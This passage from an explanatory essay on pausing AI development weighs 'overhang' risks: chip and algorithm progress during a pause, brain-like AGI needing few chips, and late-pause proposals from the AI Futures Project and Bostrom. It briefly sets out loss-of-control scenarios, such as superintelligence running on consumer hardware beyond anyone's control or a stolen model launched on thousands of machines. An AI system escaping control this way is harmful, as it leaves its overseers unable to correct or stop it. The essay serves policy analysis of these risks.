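If chip production stops but research on algorithms continues, the jump is ninefold, more than twice the jump from having four times as many chips and no better algorithms. A pause that limits only the largest training runs allows both chip production and algorithm research to add to the jump. These figures are too high if some algorithms need further adjustment to work at full scale, or if researchers leave the field because they see no future in it.

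### AI that needs little computing power

A more basic objection to these limits is that regulating large data centres would miss an AI that doesn't need one. Steven Byrnes expects developers to train brain-like AGI on about ten H100s. If that training took a month, a limit of eight H100s would delay it by about a week. Barnett describes a limit that low as very restrictive, and it would be hard to enforce among universities and small companies.

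Pausing the training of large language models could make such an AI more likely. Readers of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* worried that researchers who couldn't enlarge language models would turn to other designs, which might be harder to align. One of them thought a much better architecture was more dangerous than a large training run, and recommended studying the biggest language models while they are still safe.

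Building language models faster wouldn't solve the problem either. Companies would buy more chips for them, and those chips would still be available when someone found the brain-like algorithm. Only a limit on chips would reduce the number of copies that could run, and even a tenfold cut would leave enough for millions if Byrnes is right about how little computing power each copy needs.

### Pausing late

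Some recent proposals would pause AI only when it becomes more dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States. The first is a temporary ban on making the most advanced models more capable, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the ban would be to require companies to use all their computing power for inference.

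Such a rule would probably do little to reduce an overhang. Companies would have more capacity to sell, so they would keep earning money from their chips and might continue to buy more. When the ban ended, they could return those chips to training as soon as their contracts with customers allowed. The rule would, however, make the pause easy to check and less expensive for the companies.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists overhang as one of fourteen ways a pause could backfire. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once it ended, in a world with no experience of weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

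His main reason for avoiding long delays, however, is that superintelligence could greatly extend the lives of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. He considers only their interests, and by that measure launching it immediately is better than never launching it, even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97 per cent. People who also care about future generations could reach a very different answer.

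In many of Bostrom's models where delay makes AI safer, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is possible, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. During the pause, researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities to help them. He most favours a pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals, since the pause would end by itself when they caught up.

The world's stock of chips would grow little during a pause of this kind. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 4 per cent in two weeks, 26 per cent in three months and 58 per cent in six. These increases are small compared with the thousandfold uncertainty about how much computing power each copy would need. But when the pause began, the software would already be finished and the chips that trained it would be free. A thief who copied the model, or a manager who lost patience, could start running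 it on thousands of machines the same day.
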